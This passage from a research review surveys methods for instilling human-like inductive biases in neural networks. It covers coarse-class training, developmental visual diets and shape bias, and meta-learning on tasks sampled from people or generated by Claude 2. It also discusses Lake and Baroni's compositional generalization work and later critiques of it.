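This method still uses human knowledge indirectly, since CLIP learned from captions that people wrote and a split based on it partly reflects how people describe things. However, training on eight or more classes derived from DINOv3, which learned without captions or labels, also produced a better match with brain recordings than 1,000-class training. So did training on ten or more broad classes from WordNet. Labels based on whether an object is natural or manufactured, small or large, and usually indoors or outdoors gave similar results. The choice of classes matters, though, since classes based on raw pixel values led to a worse match than no training at all.

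Training on broad classes probably makes a network worse at telling similar things apart. A network with only eight possible answers is not directly trained to distinguish a poodle from a schnauzer. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that fine recognition requires further learning, and they suggest training on broad classes first and adding finer ones later. However, they tested each network's accuracy only on the classes it had trained on. The small network's accuracy with 1,000 classes was 74 percent, but there is no corresponding figure for a coarsely trained network that later learns those classes, so the size of the loss is unknown.

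The high scores may also depend on the test, because the THINGS choices mostly reflect distinctions between broad groups, which are what training on broad groups teaches a network. The fine triplets in Levels would be a harder test.

### Shape, texture and infant vision

Researchers have also tried to copy the conditions under which people learn to see. Much of this work concerns whether a network recognizes objects by shape or by texture. The usual test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network's shape bias is the proportion of its answers that match the shape, out of all its answers that match either the shape or the texture.

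*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) brought this difference to wide attention. It compared convolutional networks with 97 people over about 49,000 trials and concluded that the networks relied too heavily on texture. To correct this, the researchers restyled each ImageNet photograph as a painting in a randomly chosen style. Because texture no longer indicated the class, networks trained on these images had to rely more on shape, and they became more robust.

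*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used a different approach, changing the quality of the training images over time to imitate how human eyesight develops from birth to age 25. The researchers combined decades of measurements of human vision into three age-dependent changes:

- **Sharpness.** A blur filter imitates poor eyesight. For an image 224 pixels wide, the width of the blur is about 9 pixels at a visual acuity of 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at the normal adult level of 20/20.
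- **Color.** Each image is a mixture, (1 − S) × gray version + S × color version, where S rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.
- **Contrast.** A Fourier transform breaks the image into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and the program deletes those weaker than a threshold. The threshold falls with age, so faint patterns appear only later in training.

The resulting networks came close to human levels of shape bias. When the researchers tried each change separately, contrast contributed most, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. They explain that a broad pattern can be faint and carry little information about an object, while strong broad patterns usually show its overall form. Networks that saw the same kinds of images in shuffled order developed a weaker shape bias, so the benefit came partly from the order, not only from the degraded images.

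The networks also became more robust. In tests of 16 kinds of degradation, they were about twice as accurate as ordinary networks on severe noise, blur and bad weather. Under an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error, their accuracy was 39 percent, compared with 11 percent for ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks still did well against attacks like those used in their training, but they were usually worse on everyday degradations and took 4.62 times as much computing time to train.

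Some settings that increased shape bias reduced ordinary accuracy. The researchers measured this trade-off on a smaller image dataset, then used the chosen settings on ImageNet and with other network designs.

The study also raised doubts about the usual measure of shape bias. Another test used pictures of scenes whose parts together form the outline of an unrelated object. Networks trained on restyled images scored high on the usual measure but often missed these outlines and grouped the pictures mainly by scene. The networks trained on the developmental sequence grouped them by shape. A network can therefore learn to ignore texture without learning to combine separate parts into a whole.

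Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, applied a similar idea to networks that learn from unlabeled videos of objects. During training, the videos go from gray to color and from blurred to sharp, and their frames stay in order. They tested the networks on ten datasets, with tasks that included recognizing silhouettes and judging which objects are nearer. They concluded that the stages of infant vision can help explain how robust vision develops.

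None of these experiments trained networks on similarity judgments. They changed one part of the training at a time, so they are better evidence of cause than a comparison of 491 existing networks. But they support a narrower claim, that degrading images early in training makes networks rely on shape and resist image corruption. That claim doesn't cover whether these networks also learn new categories from fewer examples.

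### Different models can fit people equally well

Many studies fit a linear transform to human choices before they score a network's agreement with people. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* examined whether the best score then identifies the right model. With real people, nobody knows which model is right, so the paper used simulated experiments in which a known network replaced the human participants.

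They fitted a transform for each of 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million THINGS choices, then adjusted each network's randomness so that its answers varied about as much as people's do. In each simulation, one of the 20 networks generated a new set of choices. They then fitted all 20 again from scratch, including the one that generated the data, and checked which best predicted choices they had held back. If the method worked perfectly, the network that generated the data would always predict them best.

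With a few thousand training choices, the network that had produced the data won less than 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. With 100,000 choices, already a large experiment, it won less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80 percent of the time. The errors were systematic, with one CLIP network often winning when another network had produced the data.

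Giving every network the same number of adjustable values did not help. The main problem seems to be that the transform changes the networks themselves. Fitting to human choices moved all 20 layouts toward the same human-like arrangement, and the networks that moved farthest were the hardest to identify afterward. Even the type of training (with labels, without labels or with captions) became hard to recognize. In a larger set of 30 networks, the winner had the same type of training as the true source only 73.7 percent of the time.

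The transform makes networks better at predicting people but harder to tell apart. Sucholutsky and Griffiths, and Mehta and Bonner, compared unmodified representations, so their rankings avoid this problem. It does affect the scores of about 60 percent that many different networks reach on THINGS after a transform. Those scores show that each network contains enough information to imitate people's choices, but not that it arrived at those choices as people do.

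Real experiments are harder than these simulations because human vision, which produced the data, is not one of the candidate models. The researchers recommend restricting what the transform can change and choosing images on which the models disagree.

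## Meta-learning on tasks that come from people or from a language model

Meta-learning pushes a network toward the prior its training tasks were drawn from, so instilling a human prior requires human-like tasks. Nobody can list what people expect of every pattern or category they might meet, so researchers have instead collected many small judgments from people or asked a large language model to write realistic problems.

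### Drawing patterns from people

*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) uses a game played on a 4×4 grid. Each tile is red or white, and every tile starts covered except one red one. The player uncovers tiles one at a time, trying to find every red tile while uncovering as few white ones as possible. Each board is a separate task. A player who has found three red tiles in a row might guess that the fourth completes the line, so good expectations about patterns help the player avoid white tiles.

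There are 65,536 possible boards, too many for people to rate one by one. Kumar and colleagues instead used a method that Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gibbs Sampling with People*. A participant sees a board with one tile covered and picks the color that would make the board follow "a very simple rule". The next participant in the chain gets the resulting board with a different tile covered. The researchers ran 100 chains with 272 people. Each chain started from a random board and went through all 16 tiles 15 times, for a total of 24,000 choices across all chains.

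A two-tile example shows why this works. Suppose people believe that neighboring tiles match 80 percent of the time and that both colors are equally common. If they see a red tile, they will choose red for its neighbor 80 percent of the time. A chain of such choices will therefore show matching pairs 80 percent of the time, whatever board it started from, so its frequencies reproduce the belief even though nobody stated it.

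### Control boards and the first result

A network could do well at this game by learning which tiles tend to be red together, without learning anything like "lines" or "squares". Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues had developed a test for this in an earlier study, *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022). They generated 7×7 boards from eight rules, such as symmetry, and made control boards with similar statistics but no rule. Overall, the 800 human players did better on the rule-based boards, while all four types of network did better on the controls. But people did about equally well on both kinds of board for symmetry, and the main network did better on the rule-based boards for rectangles and crosses.

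To make controls for the human boards, the researchers trained a small network to predict a covered tile from the other 15, which it did with more than 99 percent accuracy. They then replaced the human participants with this network and ran new chains from random boards. The control boards had 7.4 red tiles on average, and the human boards had 8.4. This difference was not statistically significant, but it is almost half a standard deviation, so the match is only approximate.

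The player was a recurrent network, which carries information from one move to the next in its internal state. It trained by trial and error for a million games, gaining a point for each red tile and losing one for each white tile. The researchers scored players against a simple strategy that randomly picks covered tiles next to red ones, and lower scores are better. If that strategy averages five white tiles, with a standard deviation of two, a player who uncovers three scores −1.

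People did better on the human boards than on the controls. The network did better on the controls, even though it had trained only on human boards. Drawing tasks from people was therefore not enough to give it a human bias. The theory assumes that training finds the Bayesian solution and that there are enough tasks to define the distribution. The researchers kept only the 500 most frequent boards, which many different strategies could have fitted about equally well.

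### Adding descriptions and programs

Kumar and colleagues then gave the network a second job. While playing, it also had to predict a list of numbers that described the whole board. Training minimized

L = L_game + c · L_description,

where L_description is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual numbers, and c, which the researchers tuned, was about 0.49. Because most of the board is covered early in a game, the network can lower the second term only by working out the pattern from a few tiles.

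The researchers compared several sources for these numbers. In one version, people wrote 9 to 12 descriptions of each board, using concepts such as lines, shapes and letters, and a language model called RoBERTa turned each description into 768 numbers. For comparison, RoBERTa also encoded template-generated text that listed the row and column of every red tile.

Other versions used DreamCoder, which searched for short programs that drew each board by moving and turning a pen. With "library learning", DreamCoder could save a sequence it used often, such as the one for a U shape, as a new command. The numbers came from the neural network that guides DreamCoder's search. As another comparison, one player had to predict the color of every tile.

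| What the player also predicted | Boards on which it did better | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Control | < 0.0001 |
| The color of every tile | No significant difference | 0.252 |
| Template descriptions | Control | 0.0016 |
| Programs without a library | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with a library | Human | < 0.0001 |
| Human descriptions | Human | < 0.0001 |

The researchers trained 15 players of each kind. Those that predicted human descriptions did best on the human boards, and they did worse on the control boards than players without a second task (p = 0.021). Kumar and colleagues count both changes as signs of a human-like bias, so a player that improved equally on all boards would not count as more human-like.

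They attribute the result to abstraction. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder could build a library, and this correlation was significantly weaker without one (p = 0.0034). The comparison between the two kinds of program supports the explanation best, because both use the same basic commands. The comparison between human and template descriptions is less clear, because RoBERTa was trained on ordinary prose and may just encode "a U shape" better than a list of coordinates.

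The test may also favor abstraction, because participants were told to make boards that follow a simple rule. It also compares only average scores, so a player could show the human pattern while uncovering quite different tiles than a person would.

### Whether the boards reflect people's priors

The sampling method assumes that people choose each color as often as they believe it to be correct. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) calls this the fundamental assumption of Gibbs sampling with people, and *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) notes the same requirement for a related method. But someone who thinks that two tiles match 80 percent of the time might sensibly choose the matching color every time, and a chain of such people would produce only matching pairs.

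Harrison and colleagues derive the intermediate cases. If people try to pick the best option but judge it with some random error, the chain visits each board in proportion to p^γ, where p is the board's probability under their beliefs and γ grows as the error shrinks. With γ = 2, the two-tile chain would show matching pairs 94 percent of the time instead of 80. The frequencies of the boards could therefore have the right ranking but exaggerate people's preferences.

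A chain can also converge when there is no shared prior. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) points out that if every answer always has some chance of being chosen, the chain converges to a single distribution even when the answers fit no coherent set of beliefs. With 272 people taking turns, some inconsistency is likely.

Chance also plays a part. If each full pass through the tiles counts as one sample, the chains produced 1,500 samples, so the 500 selected boards appeared an average of at most three times each.

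*Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that the procedure matters. It reports two kinds of chain on 7×7 grids, run with 348 people. In one, each person had five seconds to memorize a board, then redrew it for the next person. In the other, one person described the board in words and the next drew it from the description.

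In theory, both kinds of chain should end with the same boards if people have the same prior for pictures and for words. The chains that passed through language produced simpler boards, and checkerboards were common only in those chains. The chains had only ten picture steps, so some may not have settled. Still, people may not have a single prior over grids, and a designer who samples a prior from people has to decide which kind of judgment to ask for.

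### Asking a language model for realistic problems

People's biases may come from the problems they meet in everyday life. If so, a network that meta-learns on similar problems should develop similar biases, but public collections of real datasets are too small for this. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 2, a language model from 2023, to write the problems instead.

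They first asked for the names of some features and two categories, such as sodium, fat and protein for telling healthy food from unhealthy. They then asked for labeled examples, such as 250, 15, 20, "healthy". This produced about 33,000 usable problems with three, four or six features. Before training, they removed the names, rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, and randomly called one category 0 and the other 1. The network could therefore learn only general facts, such as how often one feature matters more than the rest, and nothing about food itself.

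For each number of features, they trained a small transformer with in-context meta-learning to predict each label in a problem from the examples before it. They call the result ERMI, for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference".

To check how realistic the Claude problems were, they compared them with 28 real datasets, each reduced to its four most informative features. They also made artificial problems by drawing random features and dividing them with a straight boundary. A linear classifier reached about 75 percent accuracy on both the real and the Claude problems, but nearly 100 percent on the artificial ones.

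On two other measures, the Claude problems fell about halfway between the artificial problems and real data. The average correlation between features was 0.11, compared with 0.21 in real data and zero in the artificial problems. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when importance is concentrated in a few features, was 0.38, compared with 0.45 in real data and 0.32 in the artificial problems.

### Which human effects the network reproduced

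In a classic experiment from 1961, people sort eight objects that differ in shape, size and color into two categories, under six types of rule. Type 1 depends on one feature, such as color. Type 2 depends on a combination of two, such as black triangles and white squares against white triangles and black squares. Types 3 to 5 are rules with exceptions, and Type 6 requires memorizing every object. This table gives average error rates in percent, with the human figures from a 1994 replication:

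| Learner | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 | Type 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| ERMI | 5.9 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 11.7 |
| Same network, artificial linear problems | 6.9 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 14.3 | 28.8 | 42.0 |
| Same network, artificial nonlinear problems | 1.7 | 34.1 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 23.7 | 39.8 |
| Rational model of categorization | 13.3 | 22.2 | 19.0 | 17.2 | 21.3 | 33.6 |

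ERMI came closest to the human figures. The networks in the second to fourth rows share a design and differ only in their training problems, so the problems must explain most of the difference in their results. People are well known to find Type 2 clearly easier than Types 3 to 5, but it was very slightly harder for ERMI. A later paper from the same group describes ERMI's order of difficulty as the same as people's, which these figures don't support.

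ERMI reproduced two other effects more fully. With practice, people shift from comparing a new item with a category's typical member, or prototype, to comparing it with individual examples they remember. ERMI also came to rely more on individual examples, but it did so from the second block of trials, whereas people favored prototypes for the first five blocks. In the other experiment, people learned to sort drawings of rockets into categories and then classified seven new ones. ERMI favored the same category as people for six of the seven and showed no clear preference for the last.

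ERMI generally learned faster than people. Its generalizations to the new rockets reached their final pattern after two blocks, while people's took 16 or more. Jagadish and colleagues suggest that limiting the network's computing resources might narrow this gap.

### Comparison with rival models

The researchers also tested how well each model predicted people's individual choices. They estimated the share of participants whom each model explained best, penalizing models for each parameter fitted to a person's answers. ERMI has only one such parameter, which sets how random its choices are.

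Among 96 adults who learned Types 1 to 4, ERMI's share was 43 percent, barely ahead of the 41 percent for the rational model of categorization, an older Bayesian model. The rational model may have had an unfair advantage, because its settings came from an earlier study and didn't count toward the penalty. In a second experiment with 60 people, ERMI led with 32 percent, and the generalized context model, which compares new items with remembered examples, had 24 percent.

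The penalty strongly affects this comparison. In the first experiment, the generalized context model fitted people's choices better than ERMI before the penalty was applied, with an average negative log-likelihood of 177 against 201 (lower is better). That model has several parameters to fit for each person, including a weight for every feature. ERMI's advantage is therefore that it explains people's choices nearly as well with much less fitting.

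Claude 2 itself was a worse model of people than ERMI in both experiments. Claude 2 learned most of the rules almost perfectly within three blocks. A language model can evidently write problems with realistic statistics without learning from them as people do, although this result comes from only one model, released in 2023.

### Learning functions and making decisions

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two more kinds of task and compared the networks with people in 15 experiments altogether. The first new task was to predict one quantity from another, such as weight from calories eaten. About 75 percent of the roughly 10,000 problems Claude generated were closest to a straight line, and most of these lines sloped upward. The researchers report a similar pattern in 60 real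 datasets.

The resulting network learned rising lines better than falling ones, as people do, with average squared errors of 0.53 and 0.93. The researchers then compared the network with curves that 177 people had drawn through scatter plots in an experiment. Where the curves went beyond the data, the network's squared distance from people's drawings was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a network trained on a hand-written prior that also favored rising lines.

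The second new task was to choose the better of two options, such as two alien athletes described by numbers. The researchers changed the prior through the prompt, asking Claude for problems that listed the features in order of importance, problems in which every feature helped, or problems with neither condition. Networks trained on the first set relied mostly on one feature, and those trained on the second weighted the features about equally. People given the same information about the features do the same. But so did networks trained on hand-made problems, so this result isn't evidence for preferring a language model as the source.

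ERMI, which was trained on Claude's problems, best predicted the choices of an estimated 73 percent of people when the options had two features and 63 percent when they had four.

### Classifying real data from 30 examples

Jagadish and colleagues also tested whether the 2024 network, ERMI, was useful for ordinary classification. They gave it 30 labeled examples from each of 23 real datasets, again reduced to four features, and tested it on 70 more, repeating this 20 times per dataset. ERMI averaged 70.95 percent accuracy, compared with 70.51 percent for TabPFN and 70.17 percent for XGBoost. TabPFN is a network that had meta-learned on artificial problems and was then among the best methods for tables of data. XGBoost is a standard method based on decision trees.

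ERMI's 0.44-point lead over TabPFN is smaller than the reported uncertainty of either average, though the researchers call it substantial. ERMI beat TabPFN on 13 datasets, lost on nine and tied on one. The comparison with networks of ERMI's own size is more informative. ERMI was about 3.5 points more accurate than a network that size trained on artificial nonlinear problems, and 10 points more accurate than one trained on linear problems. It also did at least as well as TabPFN on average, with one sixty-fourth as many weights.

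### Distortions from the language model

The choice of language model changes the prior. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 usually wrote code that drew the features at random and then applied a simple rule, such as whether two features added up to more than a third. The resulting problems statistically resembled the artificial linear ones. A designer who used GPT-4 without checking its problems would have ended up with a quite different network.

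Jagadish and colleagues also found that the generated data reflected American and Western life, with music, food and vehicles among the most common subjects. Removing the names hides this cultural slant from the network, but it still affects the numbers.

The prompts probably also affected the problems. They described the user as a psychologist planning an experiment and said that the category should be predictable from the features. This may have made the problems tidier than those in everyday life, much as the request for a "very simple rule" shaped the grid patterns.

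Even the preference for rising lines depends partly on how variables are chosen and named. When Claude received no instruction about direction, 79 percent of the features it chose for the decision problems rose with the outcome. People usually pair practice time with skill, but they could as easily pair it with mistakes, which would make the line fall. Comparison with real datasets can't fully correct for this, because people chose and named the variables in them too.

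### What each method costs

The descriptions of the 500 grid patterns cost $1,844, at 31 to 41 cents per description. Finding the patterns also required 24,000 choices. A 7×7 grid already has about 560 trillion possible boards, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that collecting enough descriptions could become prohibitively expensive in larger environments. They suggest training a model on the human descriptions to write more, but this would bring back the risk of distortion. Using programs avoids the cost of descriptions, but someone has to design the basic commands for each new kind of task, and building a library takes much more computing as the tasks grow.

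The language-model method needs human answers only for evaluation. Its networks are small, though they trained for 500,000 steps, enough to go through each three- or four-feature problem roughly 3,000 times. Most of the work is generating the problems and checking their statistics, and the check has to be repeated for each new kind of task. Each category-learning network handles only two categories and a fixed number of features. Jagadish and colleagues are unsure whether the method would work with many more of either.

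## Meta-learning to combine learned instructions as people do

A designer who knows which skill a network lacks can also write a program that generates practice tasks for that skill, instead of collecting tasks from people or a language model. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) used this method to teach a network to combine newly learned words. A child who learns "skip" can immediately follow "skip twice" or "skip backwards", an ability called systematic generalization.

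In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't account for this ability. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", but nothing about a neural network guarantees that it will handle both. Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer on 100,000 small invented languages, and it then interpreted a new one about as accurately as people did. Critics have since found that the network fails on tasks only slightly different from those it was trained on.

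### The task and a worked example

Twenty-five people studied 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with a row of colored circles. They then had to produce the circles for ten new instructions, with the study examples still on the screen. The words and colors varied from person to person. In one version, "dax" meant red, "wif" green, "lug" blue and "zup" yellow, and three other words acted on the colors around them:

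| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | Repeats the color before it three times | dax fep → red red red |
| blicket | Puts the color before it on both sides of the color after it | wif blicket dax → green red green |
| kiki | Swaps what comes before it with what comes after it | dax kiki lug → blue red |

The study examples show that "kiki" applies last in the instruction "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", so the instruction splits there. The left part, "zup blicket wif", gives yellow green yellow, and the right part, "dax fep", gives red red red. Swapping these outputs gives red red red yellow green yellow.

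The study examples never combine "zup" with another word, never use all three function words together and never show more than four circles. Someone who solves this instruction must therefore have worked out what each word does.

People gave the correct answer 80.7 percent of the time, and 72.5 percent of the time when that answer was longer than any in the study examples. These figures exclude five people who failed attention checks, and any answers from stages in which a participant hadn't mastered the study examples.

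In 24.4 percent of their errors, people turned every word into exactly one circle, as if "fep" were a color too. Among errors on instructions with "kiki", 23.3 percent kept the circles in the order of the words, such as answering "dax kiki lug" with red blue. Lake and Baroni call these the one-to-one and iconic concatenation biases.

### What happens in a training episode

Lake and Baroni call their method meta-learning for compositionality. It is a form of in-context meta-learning, and each training episode has these steps:

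1. A program draws a new grammar. It pairs four words with colors and gives three other words random rules for repeating or reordering their neighbors.
2. The program uses this grammar to produce 14 study examples and ten queries, none with more than eight circles in its answer.
3. The network receives a query and all the study examples as one long sequence of symbols. It never receives the grammar.
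4. The network outputs a row of circles, and training adjusts the weights to make the target answer more probable.

In the next episode, "dax" might mean blue, or it might double the color before it. Memorizing word meanings is useless, so the network can do well only by working them out from the study examples. During training, it also has to reproduce the answers to the study examples.

The network had only 1.4 million weights and trained on a single graphics card. Lake and Baroni then kept the weights fixed and tested the network on the grammar that people had learned. They had excluded this grammar from training under every assignment of words and colors.

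### Human errors as training targets

Training only on correct answers would not teach a network to make human mistakes, so Lake and Baroni put some into the training targets. The target for each query was the correct answer 80 percent of the time, to match people's accuracy. The rest of the time, the program chose one of two distortions with equal probability. One replaced each word with a single circle. The other applied the grammar but had a 50 percent chance of switching the two sides of each two-sided rule, such as the one for "kiki".

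Part of the network's human-like bias therefore came from errors designed by hand. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) later replaced these errors with patterns learned from people's answers.

As the earlier calculation showed, a network trained with the logarithmic loss on a mixture of answers does best by reproducing their proportions. When Lake and Baroni sampled from the network's output probabilities, it was correct 82.4 percent of the time, close to people's 80.7 percent. On the longer answers, the network was correct 77.8 percent of the time and people 72.5 percent. The overall match results largely from the 80 percent target, though the network still had to infer an unfamiliar grammar to produce the correct answers.

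The network's types of error matched people's less well. One-to-one answers made up 56.3 percent of its errors, close to the half expected from the coin flip but more than twice the human share. Order-preserving answers made up 13.8 percent of its errors on instructions with the swapping word, compared with 23.3 percent for people. Instructions that were difficult for people were generally difficult for the network too, with a correlation of 0.79 across the ten.

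The network from the best training run got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer instead of a sampled one. Lake and Baroni chose that run for its performance on this same test, and the average over ten runs was 92.9 percent.

### Comparison with other models

Lake and Baroni also compared how well different models predicted people's individual answers. They used the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to the answers people chose. Scores closer to zero indicate better predictions.

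In a second experiment, 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", without any examples. For this task, the meta-learned network trained on some people's guesses and then predicted the guesses of others.

| Model | New instructions | Guesses without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of symbols | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| Same kind of transformer, ordinary training | −1,264.7 | – |
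| Correct rules with random lapses | −538.8 | – |
| Meta-learning, correct answers only | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Hand-written rules with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| Meta-learning with human-like answers | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| Meta-learning on both tasks together | −349.2 | −635.7 |

The transformer with ordinary training learned only from the 14 study examples and got none of the new instructions right in any of ten runs, so meta-learning made a large difference to accuracy. Much of the improvement in predicting people's responses came from the designed errors, which raised the score from −496.9 to −358.1.

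A hand-written model with the same errors did as well as the network on the new instructions. The network had a clear advantage only when people guessed without examples, where it could learn patterns in their answers that the hand-written model left out.

In a supplementary experiment, Lake and Baroni tested the network on subtler human preferences. People usually assume that a new word has a new meaning, but they become less sure after seeing two words that share one. Across the trials, 68.2 percent of people's answers followed this assumption, compared with 98.0 percent of the network's. A network trained directly on these human answers followed it 68.6 percent of the time. This network could copy the subtler preference, which the first network had not developed from related training.

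### The SCAN and COGS benchmarks

Lake and Baroni also applied the method to two standard tests of systematic generalization, this time without human errors in the training episodes. In SCAN, a network must translate commands such as "walk twice" into lists of actions, and in COGS, it must translate English sentences into logical formulas. To create episodes, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words within the existing training data. In one SCAN episode, "walk" might mean JUMP, while words such as "twice" kept their usual meanings.

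These are the error rates on new words and new combinations of words:

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN: using "jump" after one example | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN: "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN: "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS: 18 kinds of new word use | 6.08% | 0.87% |

But the meta-learned network got every answer wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than those in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. The benefit depended on what the researchers chose to vary. Shuffling the meanings of verbs and nouns gives a network practice in using new verbs and nouns, but not in handling longer or more deeply nested sentences.

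### Testing just outside the practiced range

Critics object that the network is trained on the same kind of generalization it is tested on. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. When the specific words and colors are ignored, 179 of them have a combination of rules that also appeared in training. High accuracy on these grammars could therefore come partly from recognizing familiar combinations.

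Lake and Baroni tested the network on 26 rules that never occurred in training, and it applied them with more than 99 percent accuracy. However, these rules were new arrangements of the same elements as the training rules, all had eight circles in the answer, and the queries used them only with single color words.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the released network more widely. They used the version trained only on correct answers, so the deliberate errors can't explain its failures. They kept the original grammar and study examples but generated 100 random new instructions, testing each with every assignment of words and colors. The network got 51 of the instructions right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

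One instruction that the network often failed was equivalent to "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", whose correct answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red. It answered correctly in 46 percent of the assignments, or 64 percent when the study examples were shuffled. Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this with its success on the nearly identical "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the second answer is six yellow circles, so a mistake in their order wouldn't show.

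The effect of color is harder to excuse, because a learner that had grasped the rule would do equally well with green and yellow. With the study examples in their original order, accuracy on the first instruction was 62 percent when the word missing from the combined examples meant green, but only 16 percent when it meant yellow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced the rule "repeat three times" with other numbers of repetitions. Training had included rules that produced two to eight circles. Outside this range, the network couldn't learn to repeat a color once or nine times, and it couldn't copy an answer from its study examples. Within the range, accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose. This decline may partly be due to total length, since seven repetitions inside a longer instruction can require more than the eight circles allowed in training.

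Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles. It couldn't reliably learn to repeat a color four times, even though it had practiced with both shorter and longer rules, so length can't explain this failure. They expect that people would have no trouble with this, but they did not test people.

Woydt and colleagues found that the released network got only 41 percent of answers right on its worst validation grammar, where it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times". They appear to have tested the version trained with human-like errors, which would get roughly one answer in five wrong by design, but that accounts for only part of the shortfall.

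### Does practice count?

Irie and Lake (2024) argue in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* that practice is the point of meta-learning. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for handling new combinations, so a network that fails at them may have lacked the incentive to learn the skill rather than the capacity. They make the same argument about forgetting, since a network that learns tasks one after another is usually scored only on the current task and isn't penalized for forgetting earlier ones. Meta-learning makes the desired skill part of the training objective and gives the network many chances to improve at it.

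This is a good reply to the claim that standard networks can't learn to combine words systematically, but it doesn't show that they learn to do so in general. Irie and Lake acknowledge that a network trained this way probably won't generalize to very different problems. Lake and Baroni likewise conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries go beyond its study examples.

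*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) offers two interpretations of this limit. People may be able to combine ideas in truly unfamiliar kinds of task, in which case the network is an inadequate model of them. Or human compositionality may also come from a learning process shaped by earlier experience, in which case it may have similar limits. Lake and Baroni note that preschool children seem better than infants at combining functions, which could be a result of learning. But they don't consider training on thousands of artificial grammars a realistic account of childhood, and Irie and Lake knew of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kind and amount of experience children have.

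Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even perfect test results wouldn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why systematic minds exist at all. A machine could handle a language with only four sentences ("Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bob", "Bob sees Ann" and "Bob sees Bob") by storing a list of them, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three. A system that stores "Ann", "Bob" and "sees" separately, with a rule for combining them, would explain this. On this view, meta-learning can make a particular network behave systematically without explaining why human minds are always systematic.

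Looking inside a network could at least show whether it uses such parts. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) traces how a small transformer solves a compositional task and translates the mechanism into readable pseudocode. Editing the network's internal activity according to this account changed its behavior. Such evidence shows how one network combines its inputs, but not that training will reliably produce the same mechanism in others.

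### Spatial puzzles and language models

The method also works outside language. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaced the invented words with features of colored shapes on a 10×10 grid. In one episode, L-shaped objects move down one step, green objects flip horizontally, and objects near a gray diagonal grow upward. Twelve study examples show these changes one or two at a time. The network must then predict the result of applying all three to a green L-shaped object near a gray diagonal.

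A transformer with 5.7 million weights was trained on about 83,000 such episodes. On combinations of three changes that were absent from training, it got 78 percent of the grids exactly right, and the average over four ways of dividing the data was 87 percent. That average fell to 21 percent without the study examples that showed two of the three changes together.

Without special training for the task, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini all scored below 3 percent on the same puzzles. An eight-billion-weight language model adapted to similar puzzles scored 0.7 percent at first and 78 percent after further training on the study examples from the test puzzles. This supports Irie and Lake's emphasis on practice, since brief, relevant training mattered far more than the model's size.

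In 2023, Lake and Baroni also gave GPT-4 their original task. It got 58 percent of the answers right when the examples and questions were sorted from shortest to longest answer, but only 14 percent when they were in random order. All these general-purpose models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

Larger language models may get some of this practice from ordinary text. Irie and Lake point out that a passage often introduces a new term and then uses it in a new phrase, so predicting the next word requires the model to learn the term and combine it with others. Griffiths and colleagues report that such models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by writing a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem. But the models don't always treat the same instruction the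 same way, since changes in capitalization or spelling can still make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

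## Distilling Bayesian models of concept learning, then tuning on human answers

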